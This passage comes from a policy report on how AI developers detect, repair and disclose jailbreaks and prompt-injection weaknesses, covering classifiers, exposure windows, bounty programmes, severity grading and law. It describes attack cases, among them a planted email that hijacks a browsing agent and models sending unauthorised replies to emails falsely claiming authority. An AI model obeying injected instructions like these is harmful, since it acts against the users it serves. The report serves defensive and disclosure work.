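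Retraining changes the model itself. OpenAI retrains the agent in Atlas, a web browser that can click and type on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, itself a language model, that writes a hostile message, tests it on a simulated copy of the agent, and revises it based on the response. In one test, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

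The automated attacker found methods that OpenAI's human red team and outside reporters had not. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against them and gave it to all Atlas users, but it published no figures on how much the attacks' success rate fell.

### Blocking a family of jailbreaks from one example

A developer can block the exact wording of a reported jailbreak almost at once, but an attacker can reword it just as quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) appears to be the first test of whether a developer can block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. The researchers used six methods of attack, such as putting a request into code or leading up to it over several turns. For each method, they had a language model write 1,000 variations on the successful examples they had observed. They then used the variations to train a classifier that reads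 incoming requests.

Given one example of each attack method, this defence cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6% and that of altered attacks by 93.6%. Among coded requests, for example, the original attacks used a letter-shifting cipher or numerical character codes, and the altered ones used Morse code.

When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier on the observed examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across both sets. With 1,000 generated variations per method, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. Another defence, which searched for patterns in the text, did well against the original attacks but much worse against the altered ones.

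The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. However, Peng and colleagues took the harmless requests for both training and testing from the same collection of chats, so a company whose customers ask different things might see more refusals.

They had also chosen the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker would adapt to the new classifier. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that defences that look strong against fixed attacks become much less reliable once attackers learn from failed attempts. A developer therefore has to keep repeating the exercise.

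Peng and colleagues point to a more serious limit of quick repairs. They work well when an attacker needs many exchanges to do harm, because the developer can step in partway. But if a single answer could cause a disaster, a repair made after the first successful attack comes too late to make up for weak testing.

Later work suggests the approach is practical. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to block some attacks based on fixed templates after only two updates, with little loss of performance on ordinary prompts. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), Ming, Chen and colleagues report on a system that Sangfor, a Chinese security company where some of them work, has used since April 2026. In two months, the system trained Sangfor's classifier to handle 14 of 15 new threats.

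Each repair took 16 to 24 hours. Staff spent about two hours confirming the threat and gathering at least 30 examples. Software then took about five hours to write training data, three to check it and six to train the classifier. Repairs that needed a second round of training took eight more hours. Sangfor's analysts had previously needed 40 to 90 hours per threat and could handle three or four new threats a month.

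The one failure was an attack in a language that the models that wrote the training data handled poorly. Red teams also tend to neglect such languages, so a weakness there is easier to miss and harder to repair. The system handles only single requests or exchanges, so it cannot yet repair a weakness that an attacker exploits over a long conversation.

Ming and colleagues also ran *AdaptiveGuard*'s method on six of the new threats. It handled new disguises for familiar requests fairly well, but completely missed two new kinds of misinformation because the text looked ordinary. Sangfor learns of such gaps mainly from its customers. Sangfor's figures for its own product deserve some caution, but they support Peng and colleagues' main point that blocking a new family of attacks can take about a day, although that doesn't include the time it takes somebody to notice the attack.

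### Weaknesses with no complete fix

Prompt injection, the method behind the planted resignation email, is the main example of a weakness that developers can reduce but perhaps never remove. David C and OpenAI both doubt that anyone will fully prevent it, even as OpenAI retrains the Atlas agent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a research review, concludes that existing defences lower the risk but do not solve the problem in general.

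Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, explain why using the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The assistant should act on that statement if it is true, but the same email is an attack if it is false. A rule that ignores such statements will block genuine approvals, and a rule that accepts them will let forgeries through.

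They argue informally and assume that the assistant cannot check the claim. An assistant that could ask the department head would avoid the dilemma but interrupt people more often.

Current defences handled such cases badly in their experiments. Two classifiers built to detect prompt injection did little better than chance at distinguishing neutral emails from ones that falsely claimed authority. When the user had asked only for a summary, a model that its developers had trained to resist injection sent an unauthorised reply to 88% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54% for the model it was based on.

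A theorem in *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) covers a narrower case, a filter that rewrites dangerous prompts, leaves safe ones alone, and treats similar prompts in similar ways. If a safe prompt is changed little by little until it becomes dangerous, the filter leaves every safe version unchanged. It must therefore also leave the version exactly on the boundary unchanged, and it can change those just beyond it only slightly. The theorem does not apply to a classifier that blocks requests, because blocking is an abrupt change. It also does not cover checks on the model's answers or review by people. It therefore does not prove that safeguards like Fable 5's must fail.

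Another approach is to limit what a deceived model can do. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) makes an agent list every action that would change something, such as sending an email or paying a bill, before it reads any outside text. Ordinary code then rejects any recipient or amount that the user did not state. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, while 16.7% succeeded against the same models without protection.

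But the agents completed only 28.1% of harmless tasks, down from 59.4%. Xu and colleagues attribute most of this drop to poor planning by the models. Nearly all of the models were small, so the drop may be less severe for larger ones. An attacker can still influence what the agent writes in a message or tells the user.

David C similarly advises that an agent reading a stranger's email should have no more power than the stranger while it does so. He also recommends logging failed actions, because attackers usually have to practise before they succeed. If the remaining risk is too great, he suggests not using a language model for the job.

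### What blocked requests cost

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. At launch, they blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model, even when users asked about laboratory results or symptoms. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". In outside tests, Fable 5 refused 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

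Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update on 7 August that cut blocked biology requests by about 85%. The company had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice, producing new training data and retraining the classifier. It still blocks virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so professional drug researchers cannot rely on the model. As an example of the difficulty, Anthropic cites captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

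In this case, relaxing a safeguard took longer than tightening one. Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique within 18 days, but the improved biology classifier arrived 59 days after launch. A developer under pressure can quickly block a whole subject, but before allowing part of it again, the developer needs evidence that the dangerous part will stay blocked.

Even a very accurate classifier can stop far more harmless requests than attacks, because attacks are rare. Suppose a model receives a billion requests a day, including 10,000 attacks. A classifier that catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 0.05% of everything else will stop 9,900 attacks and about 500,000 harmless requests. If a hurried repair doubles the rate of wrongful blocks to 0.1%, another 500,000 harmless requests a day will get a worse answer or none.

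A good repair can reduce both kinds of error. Sangfor's original classifier blocked 67% of harmless role-play requests in one test. After Ming and colleagues trained it on harmful and harmless examples in the same style, it blocked under 2% of the harmless ones and still caught about 98% of the harmful ones. This repair dealt with one narrow threat, for which there were plenty of examples. The task is harder for Anthropic's classifiers because a defender and an attacker may ask the same question about a piece of code.

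### How far a fix reaches

The developer of a hosted model can change it for everyone within hours, while the organisations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to fully fix an exploited software flaw. But businesses that build products on a hosted model often keep using one dated version so that the model's behaviour does not change unexpectedly. A rollback or a retrained model does not reach them while they stay on that version.

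An updated classifier can still protect these businesses if the developer also runs it on requests to old versions. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to both Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. But it has to train one part of these safeguards separately for each model, so every old version in service adds work.

Developers can see what share of their traffic goes to each old model version. If they published these shares, outsiders would have an equivalent of the patch-uptake figures for software.

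Old open-weight models also stay in use. In mid-2026, Sangfor's product was running on a classifier built from Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight model released in 2025. Xu and colleagues included a 2024 version of Llama 3.1 when they tested agents in November 2026. These two cases don't establish how many people still use old models. Sangfor has staff who can repair its copy, but many other users probably do not.

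Fixing a model to prevent misuse differs from patching software by more than slow uptake suggests. The owner of a vulnerable server wants the patch because it protects the server. But if an open-weight model will help design a weapon, a person who wants the weapon will not install the fix. For accidental failures, such as bad medical advice, owners do have a reason to update, so the comparison with software works better.

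### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which someone can exploit a weakness, from when anyone first discovers it until a fix reaches the system. It is the total time needed to detect, assess and fix the weakness and get the fix to users. The table gives an invented example, in days, ending when half of all users are protected. The software figures for fixing and reaching users are close to those of Project Zero and Verizon.

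| Stage | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Installed software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Assess | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fix | 1 | 14 | 40 |
| Reach half of users | Under 1 | 180 | 40 |
| Total | About 13 | 206 | 92 |

For the hosted model, halving the time to fix the weakness would save half a day, while halving the time to detect it would save five days. In the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police, detection and reporting took two months, so a one-day repair would have been less than 2% of the window. Developers of hosted models should therefore put more effort into noticing failures than into speeding up repairs that already take a day.

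For the open-weight model, even an instant fix would remove only 14 of the 206 days, and an attacker can keep using an unfixed copy indefinitely. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models because the developer has so little control afterwards.

A partial repair can shorten the effective window considerably. Suppose a full fix takes ten days, but a new system prompt deployed after one day stops 80% of attacks. Users face one day of attacks at the full rate and nine days at a fifth of it, which does as much harm as 2.8 days without a repair.

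### How many people it takes

Suppose a developer receives 40 reports of weaknesses a week and each takes an analyst six hours to reproduce, assess and pass on. That is 240 hours of work, which fills the time of six analysts working 40-hour weeks. If 80 reports arrive one week, the team ends it with 240 hours of unfinished work. It has no spare time to catch up, so every later report waits about a week.

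Eight analysts have 320 hours a week, and the normal workload takes 75% of that. After the same surge, they would have 160 hours of work left over and would clear it in two weeks.

Analysts need spare time even without a surge, because reports arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. Erlang C, a formula that call centres use to plan staffing, gives the average wait if reports arrive at random during working hours. With eight analysts, a report waits about 1.1 working hours before someone starts on it. With seven it waits about 3.7 hours, and with six the queue grows without limit.

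Round-the-clock cover adds a second requirement. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes 4.2 full-time analysts, before allowing for holidays and illness. The team of eight can manage that if the person on duty also works through the queue. It could not keep two people on duty, because that would take 336 hours a week and the team works 320.

No realistic team could review every submission by hand. Fable 5's private bounty drew 2,000 submissions before launch. Reviewing them at six hours each would have taken eight analysts more than eight months. Developers need a quick first check, and the severity scale Anthropic drafted with its partners begins with one. An assessor first asks how much the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond what existing tools provide. If it adds nothing, the assessment stops.

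Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that makes a model find the Log4Shell flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would not help an attacker now, because every scanner detects the flaw.

If half of the 40 reports needed only an hour, the weekly work would fall from 240 hours to 140, and five analysts could do it at 70% load. The risk is that an assessor might judge a technique by the one example in the report. Amazon's finding would probably have scored zero on this first question, although the technique might have revealed more on harder code. Anthropic lets assessors raise a score but not lower it, and lists the lack of a quick repair as one reason to raise it.

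Repairs can also become the bottleneck. If 5% of the reports revealed a new technique, the developer would have to make about nine repairs a month, more than twice what Sangfor's analysts could manage by hand. Sangfor's automated system could keep up, since each repair takes a day or less.

### What a developer needs to have ready

The developer has to prepare for each part of the exposure window before a weakness appears. It needs logs to show who has used the weakness and for how long, and someone on duty to read reports. It also needs an earlier version of the model to restore, tests to check a repair before release, and a person with the authority to switch the model off.

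| Capacity | What developers have published |
|---|---|
| Logs kept long enough | Anthropic keeps 30 days of conversations with its most capable models |
| Round-the-clock triage | Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was creating a team for this |
| A tested rollback | OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o in about a day; Sangfor can discard a bad update |
| Regression tests | Sangfor sets pass marks for new and old threats |
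| Authority to withdraw | Anthropic promises immediate mitigations for the worst jailbreaks but names nobody who can withdraw a model |

A promise to set up a team is weak evidence that the team works. According to Website Planet, xAI promised a team to monitor Grok after an incident in May 2025. Two months later, a faulty update still ran for 16 hours.

Regression tests check that a repair has not broken something that used to work. Sangfor uses a score from 0 to 100 that counts both missed threats and wrongly blocked requests. A new classifier must score at least 95 on the new threat and lose no more than five points on any earlier threat. Sangfor also trains each classifier afresh from the same base model, so reverting to the previous classifier completely removes a bad update. This is practical for a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters, but not for the large models most of the public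 uses.

Developers need to rehearse the decision to withdraw a model as much as the technical steps. On 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act, which is too little time to work out who has the authority to decide or which customers to warn. The technical steps evidently worked, since the public lost access within hours of the formal order.

Eight analysts at $200 an hour would cost about $3.3 million a year, which is modest for a large developer. A small company that releases an open-weight model might not be able to afford that team, and would have less use for it because the company cannot repair copies people have already downloaded.

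Keeping logs intrudes more on privacy. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attackers send hundreds of slightly different prompts, a pattern that can be seen only by comparing them. The 30-day retention rule took effect on the day Anthropic released Fable 5 and applies to businesses that had previously arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open those that automated systems flag, and the company records every access.

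The hidden software campaigns that Bilge and Dumitras found lasted 312 days on average, so a 30-day log would have covered only the last tenth of a typical one. Yet even the 30-day rule drove some users away. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 because it would have had to let Anthropic store its secret questions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting the rule to be unpopular and a risk to its business.

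OpenAI announced an alternative in August 2026. Its system looks for suspicious patterns across conversations and sends the company only a narrow warning signal, while the text stays with the customer or under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic then designed a similar arrangement with more than 100 customers, who pay their own cloud provider for the storage. Until Anthropic's arrangement is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 with no retention at all, so Anthropic has fewer records to search than it had planned.

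Under Anthropic's new arrangement, warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee reviews them. This works when someone has stolen a bank's credentials, but not when the customer is the attacker. Anthropic may also learn of a new jailbreak late, or never, if customers don't share their warnings.

Anthropic's rule for keeping conversations covers only models that could help with a major attack, where the case for keeping them is strongest. But the false tip to the police came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that the rule does not cover. For agents like this one, a developer could keep only a record of the websites they visited and the forms they submitted. This would reveal much less about users than full conversations, so a developer could reasonably keep it for longer than 30 days.

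## Surveys and rules: how AI weaknesses are reported and disclosed

A developer can fix a weakness only after learning of it, and outsiders often find weaknesses first. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software generally has somewhere to report it, a rough idea of how long the vendor has to act, and a right to publish eventually. Someone who finds a jailbreak may have none of these, depending on the developer and on what the jailbreak makes the model do.

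### What AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues found that 36% of AI vendors had no channel for reports. Their sample consisted of 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, across nine categories of AI product. The researchers searched bounty platforms, web search results and the companies' own sites for disclosure policies. They found none at 96 companies and collected policies from the other 168. Only 48 companies, or 18% of the sample, mentioned weaknesses specific to AI.

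Model providers do better than these averages. Only 8% had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms. Someone who jailbreaks a well-known chatbot can therefore usually find where to report it, but the company may not want that kind of report.

| Kind of weakness | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
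| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

These counts are small because most policies mention neither jailbreaks nor hallucinations. The three policies that accept jailbreaks are 27% of the 11 that mention them, but about 1% of the 264 companies. A company whose policy omits these problems might still act on a report, but the finder cannot know that in advance.

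Vendors mostly accept reports of weaknesses that harm the company or its customers and exclude those that harm other people. Google told researchers that it cares about model extraction because models contain valuable intellectual property. It excludes jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session". That is a good reason to exclude a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear, but a poor reason to exclude one that produces instructions for making a weapon, because the victims would be people other than the user.

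Piao and colleagues also counted the reasons policies gave for excluding AI weaknesses. The most common were a lack of demonstrable impact (eight cases) and the view that the behaviour was expected (seven). Five cited results that nobody could reliably reproduce, and four low risk. Only two cited the vendor's inability to patch the problem, although that is the hardest objection to answer.

The researchers compared the policies with 1,130 entries in a public database of AI incidents. Most of the incidents involved harmful content, while the policies focused on technical attacks. The database probably overrepresents harmful content, because journalists and users supply its entries and can easily spot a bad answer. The policy data also end in August 2025, and the leading developers have since opened several new channels.

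### The leading developers' channels

Anthropic runs a public bounty programme for flaws in its code and infrastructure. The programme's May 2026 terms exclude jailbreaks but give an email address for reporting them. Anthropic opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when the model returned in July. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes an invitation-only programme for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* also lists a web form for biological jailbreaks.

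OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, mainly for attacks on AI agents and accounts. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biological bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the confidentiality terms of Anthropic's cyber and invitation-only programmes, and the reporting routes at Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

| Channel | In scope | Who may report | Payment | Confidentiality | Right to publish |
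|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public bounty | Code and infrastructure; jailbreaks by email only | Almost anyone | For software flaws | Until Anthropic confirms in writing | Yes, with agreed timing |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks | Anyone | None | No non-disclosure agreement | Yes, with agreed timing |
| Anthropic, invitation-only | Universal jailbreaks for weapons of mass destruction | Accepted applicants | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | Covers even repaired jailbreaks | Only with consent |
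| Anthropic, web form | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | Anyone | None mentioned | None stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, account abuse; no jailbreaks | Anyone may apply | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Covers all prompts, answers and findings | Only with consent |
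| Google, buttons in the product | Single bad answers | Any user | None | None stated | Not stated |
| SpaceXAI, email address | Problems with the model | Anyone | None mentioned | None stated | Not stated |

A researcher who gets Fable 5 to write ransomware can therefore publish the finding once Anthropic has agreed the date, but one in the invitation-only programme who gets a Claude model to explain how to grow a pathogen may never be allowed to disclose it, even after Anthropic has fixed the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the cyber channel after the US government forced it to withdraw Fable 5.

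There is also a safety argument for treating biology differently. Software owners can patch a flaw that a jailbreak exposes, but nobody can immunize people against a new pathogen in a few weeks. This justifies keeping the prompts and the model's answers secret, but not hiding that a jailbreak existed or how long the developer took to block it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) keeps findings and communications secret as well.

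Anyone can report a jailbreak to Anthropic through its web form or email address. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem, in Anthropic's case, when they say that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for weapons of mass destruction. However, the form covers only biological threats, and Anthropic does not commit on that page to answering.

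A reporting address is of little use if nobody reads the messages. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Google's users can press a thumbs-down button under a bad answer, but they cannot describe the method that produced it, so Google may block that answer without learning about the technique.

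OpenAI accepts a prompt injection in its Safety Bug Bounty only if it works at least half the time. A threshold makes reports easier to check, but this one is high for an attack that takes no extra effort to repeat. If 10,000 agents read a web page with a hidden injection that works 10% of the time, it will hijack about 1,000 of them. The finder could still ask OpenAI to consider the injection individually, since the company makes exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy.

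The payments are less generous once researchers' time is counted. A researcher who values their time at $200 an hour and expects to spend 100 hours needs a 40% chance of winning $50,000 to break even. Anthropic's cyber programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic itself has warned that some people who find jailbreaks may sell them to criminals if legitimate channels don't pay well.

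### Grading a jailbreak

Developers also need to decide which reports are urgent. Anthropic and its partners drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after the dispute over Amazon's finding, so that companies and governments could discuss a jailbreak in the same terms. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores.

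| Criterion | Scores high when | Scores low when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The answers match an expert's work or save experts much time, with severe consequences | Attackers could already do the same with existing tools |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and types of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work of turning the technique into an attack | The attacker needs great skill with language models |
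| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder has kept it secret |

Suppose a researcher reports a paragraph posted on a public forum. Anyone who pastes it in front of a request gets working attacks on web servers, phones and factory equipment, good enough to save an expert weeks of work. The paragraph would get the highest score on every criterion and count as CJS-4. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's examples of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables the safeguards for many kinds of attack.

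If the same paragraph produced only attacks that free tools already provide, it would be CJS-0, however many people had seen it.

Suppose instead that the researcher invented the paragraph after months of work and told only Anthropic. The discoverability score would fall to zero, lowering the total. If someone later posted the text online, the score would rise again, even though the model had not changed. Developers therefore have to regrade a jailbreak whenever it becomes easier to obtain.

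The scale overstates how much protection secrecy provides. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is shortening its deadlines for other companies' software partly because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks, since attackers can use AI to search for those too. An automated search might take days to reproduce a confidential finding that took an expert months, so a score of zero will sometimes be too low.

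Assessors can correct for this by raising a level at their discretion. The reasons Anthropic lists include a single output dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with another unresolved finding. But this discretion makes grades less consistent between companies, and the scale was meant to make them consistent.

The draft covers only cyberattacks, so a company that receives a report of a biological jailbreak has to grade it by some other standard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers often keep those standards private. They also point out that a developer has a reason to grade leniently, since admitting to a universal jailbreak damages its reputation. Outsiders could check for lenient grading if developers published their grades and the reasons for them.

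### Proposals for a better system

Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, made three proposals for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Finders would use a standard report form, so that developers could quickly reproduce and sort the flaws. Developers would run broad disclosure programmes and promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company the flaw affects.

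Legal protection matters because looking for a jailbreak usually breaks the rules that users agree to. Anthropic's public bounty includes a promise not to sue people who research in good faith, but Anthropic alone decides whether they did. Piao and colleagues found some form of legal protection in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others. Even so, a promise tied to a programme may not cover a jailbreak that the programme excludes.

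In *From bugs to bypasses*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) consider how to adapt existing software practice into disclosure programmes for safeguard bypasses, their term for techniques such as jailbreaks. Professional Security reports that they propose principles for both bounty and disclosure programmes. The principles draw on the NCSC's software disclosure toolkit and on AISI's experience of judging the public competition it ran with Gray Swan AI.

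The two bodies see these programmes as a way to keep safeguards effective after release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They also warn that a company without adequate preparation might mishandle the reports it receives. If a developer invites reports before it has staff to read them, frustrated finders may publish what they found instead.

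Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) would start with the non-disclosure agreements. Under their proposal, an agreement could cover complete prompts and harmful answers, but it would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. Researchers could also report a weakness to governments and to any other company whose model shared it. Developers would accept reports all year and publish their standards for grading severity. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

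A longer-term proposal is an independent clearing house to handle reports for the whole industry. It would check who the finders are, grade their reports, tell all affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards, it would pay the finder from a fund supplied by the developers and publish how long each model's repairs took.

Those repair times would be particularly useful because outsiders can count published jailbreaks but rarely learn when a developer received a report or blocked the technique. With both dates, they could calculate each company's median repair time and see whether it was improving, much as Project Zero does for software vendors.

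A clearing house would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks for every major model, which would attract criminals and spies. It could reduce this risk by deleting prompts once developers had confirmed their fixes, but it could then no longer test whether the old techniques had started working again. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which finds jailbreaks and tests models for developers, so his organisation would probably benefit from better reporting channels. He and Barton-Cooper also have direct experience of the current ones.

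FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool released in July 2026, already does some of what a clearing house would do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that it sends reports into CERT/CC's coordination process for software flaws, so a finder doesn't need to know which department of which company to contact. The project, by researchers from six US universities, is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

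### The case against open channels

Google has argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its view that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Piao and colleagues report that Google also told researchers that full mitigation might be completely infeasible. If so, a researcher who expects a patch will be disappointed, and a company that pays for each new phrasing of a jailbreak could keep paying without making the model safer.

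Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues support this claim for known kinds of attack, and Sangfor has done this for its own product in about a day. Google is right that new kinds will keep appearing, but that makes early reports of each one more useful.

Publishing a jailbreak is more dangerous when the developer can only partly block it, because a reader might find a rewording that still works. Withholding the prompt reduces that risk, but the more a finder withholds, the harder the claim is for other researchers to check. Pliny the Liberator's screenshots of Fable 5 were open to dispute partly because outsiders could not tell which model had written the answers. A third party could solve much of this problem by privately reproducing jailbreaks and confirming that they work.

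AI has also made reports easy to write. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme. Anthropic's bounty rules require a working demonstration and let staff dismiss false reports written by AI. Concern about false reports is reasonable, since curl's developers rejected more than half of the 34 unreviewed reports they published from Anthropic's own tools.

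Jailbreak reports should be easier to filter than reports of software flaws. A developer can automatically run the submitted prompt against a fixed set of forbidden questions, several times each, and discard the report if the model refuses every time. If 1,000 reports arrive in a week and 95% fail this check, the staff have only 50 to read. The check would miss techniques that need a long conversation or a particular tool, so a person would still have to read those reports. It would not help with reports of flattery, where the dispute is about whether the behaviour is a flaw.

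Private programmes avoid the flood of reports by admitting only selected people, but they also lose finders who refuse to sign the agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite largely critical reactions to OpenAI's biological bounty on the forum Hacker News, including one from a user who was interested but said the agreement's terms were too demanding. Nobody has measured how many skilled people stay away for this reason. A developer could find out cheaply by opening a second channel with narrower terms and comparing the reports.

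Fear of lawsuits may be a less public reason that companies avoid reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help people who later sue the developer. A company that never acknowledges a report creates less evidence against itself. This might explain some of the silence, although an overworked safety team might also fail to reply, and outsiders couldn't tell which was the cause.

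### One jailbreak, several developers

The same jailbreak often works on models from different companies. *Policy Pulse* therefore argues that universal jailbreaks are coordination problems rather than bugs in one vendor's product. Anthropic accepted the need for coordination some time ago. Its *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* says that developers need a process for telling each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

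The confidentiality terms can make it harder to warn other affected companies. In its public bounty, Anthropic says it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations, and its cyber channel also lets a finder tell other affected companies. The agreements for the biological programmes do not clearly allow this, so a jailbreak that works on both Claude and ChatGPT might be reported to only one of the two companies. These programmes deal with the most dangerous jailbreaks, which the other company has the most reason to want to know about.

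Someone who finds a weakness and can tell every developer about it still has to choose when to publish. Suppose five developers each have an 80% chance of blocking a technique within a week and a 97% chance within 30 days, independently of one another. The chance that all five have blocked it is then only 33% after a week, but 86% after 30 days. A week is therefore too short for five developers, even if it would usually be enough for one.

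The longer a finder waits to disclose a technique, the more likely someone else is to find it. If the chance of that is 20% a month, it is about 5% after a week, 20% after 30 days and 49% after 90 days. These figures are invented, but rediscovery is probably faster for jailbreaks than the 15% to 20% a year that Herr, Schneier and Morris found for popular software, because more people can look for jailbreaks and an ordinary account is all they need. If the rate were near 20% a month, the 90-day wait traditional in software would be hard to justify for jailbreaks.

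Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) moves in this direction for software. The company will allow 30 days for serious flaws from 2027 and 45 days, instead of 90, for the rest. It has not set itself a matching deadline. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy does not generally cover reports that outsiders make to the company, which fall under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. Under that policy, Anthropic supports the right to publish but asks finders to wait for written notice. Anthropic could commit to the same 30 days for a severe jailbreak, which would give finders a date without forcing them to publish the prompt.

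Unlike software vendors, developers of hosted models can repair a weakness without giving attackers a patch to study. Attackers may notice that the technique has stopped working on one model, but someone who doesn't already know the technique would learn very little from that. Each developer can therefore deploy its repair as soon as it is ready, and the embargo needs to control only the publication date.

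A month is a reasonable default wait before disclosing a jailbreak that affects several hosted models, though developers should aim to make a first repair much sooner. If attackers are already using the jailbreak, developers should have only days. The finder should publish a general description on the agreed date even if one company has not responded, since otherwise the slowest company could delay publication for everyone. The finder has a stronger reason to withhold the prompt permanently when the jailbreak affects an open-weight model, because some copies may never be repaired.

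### What the law requires

Four laws in California, New York and the European Union are relevant to reporting, but none requires a developer to open a channel for people to report jailbreaks.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What must reach the authorities | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
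| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents similar to California's | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
| EU AI Act | Duty since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026 | Vulnerabilities under active attack, and severe security incidents | First warning in 24 hours; fuller notice in 72 hours |

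SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also accepts reports from the public. The law's four kinds of incident include unauthorised access to a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, loss of control over a model with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

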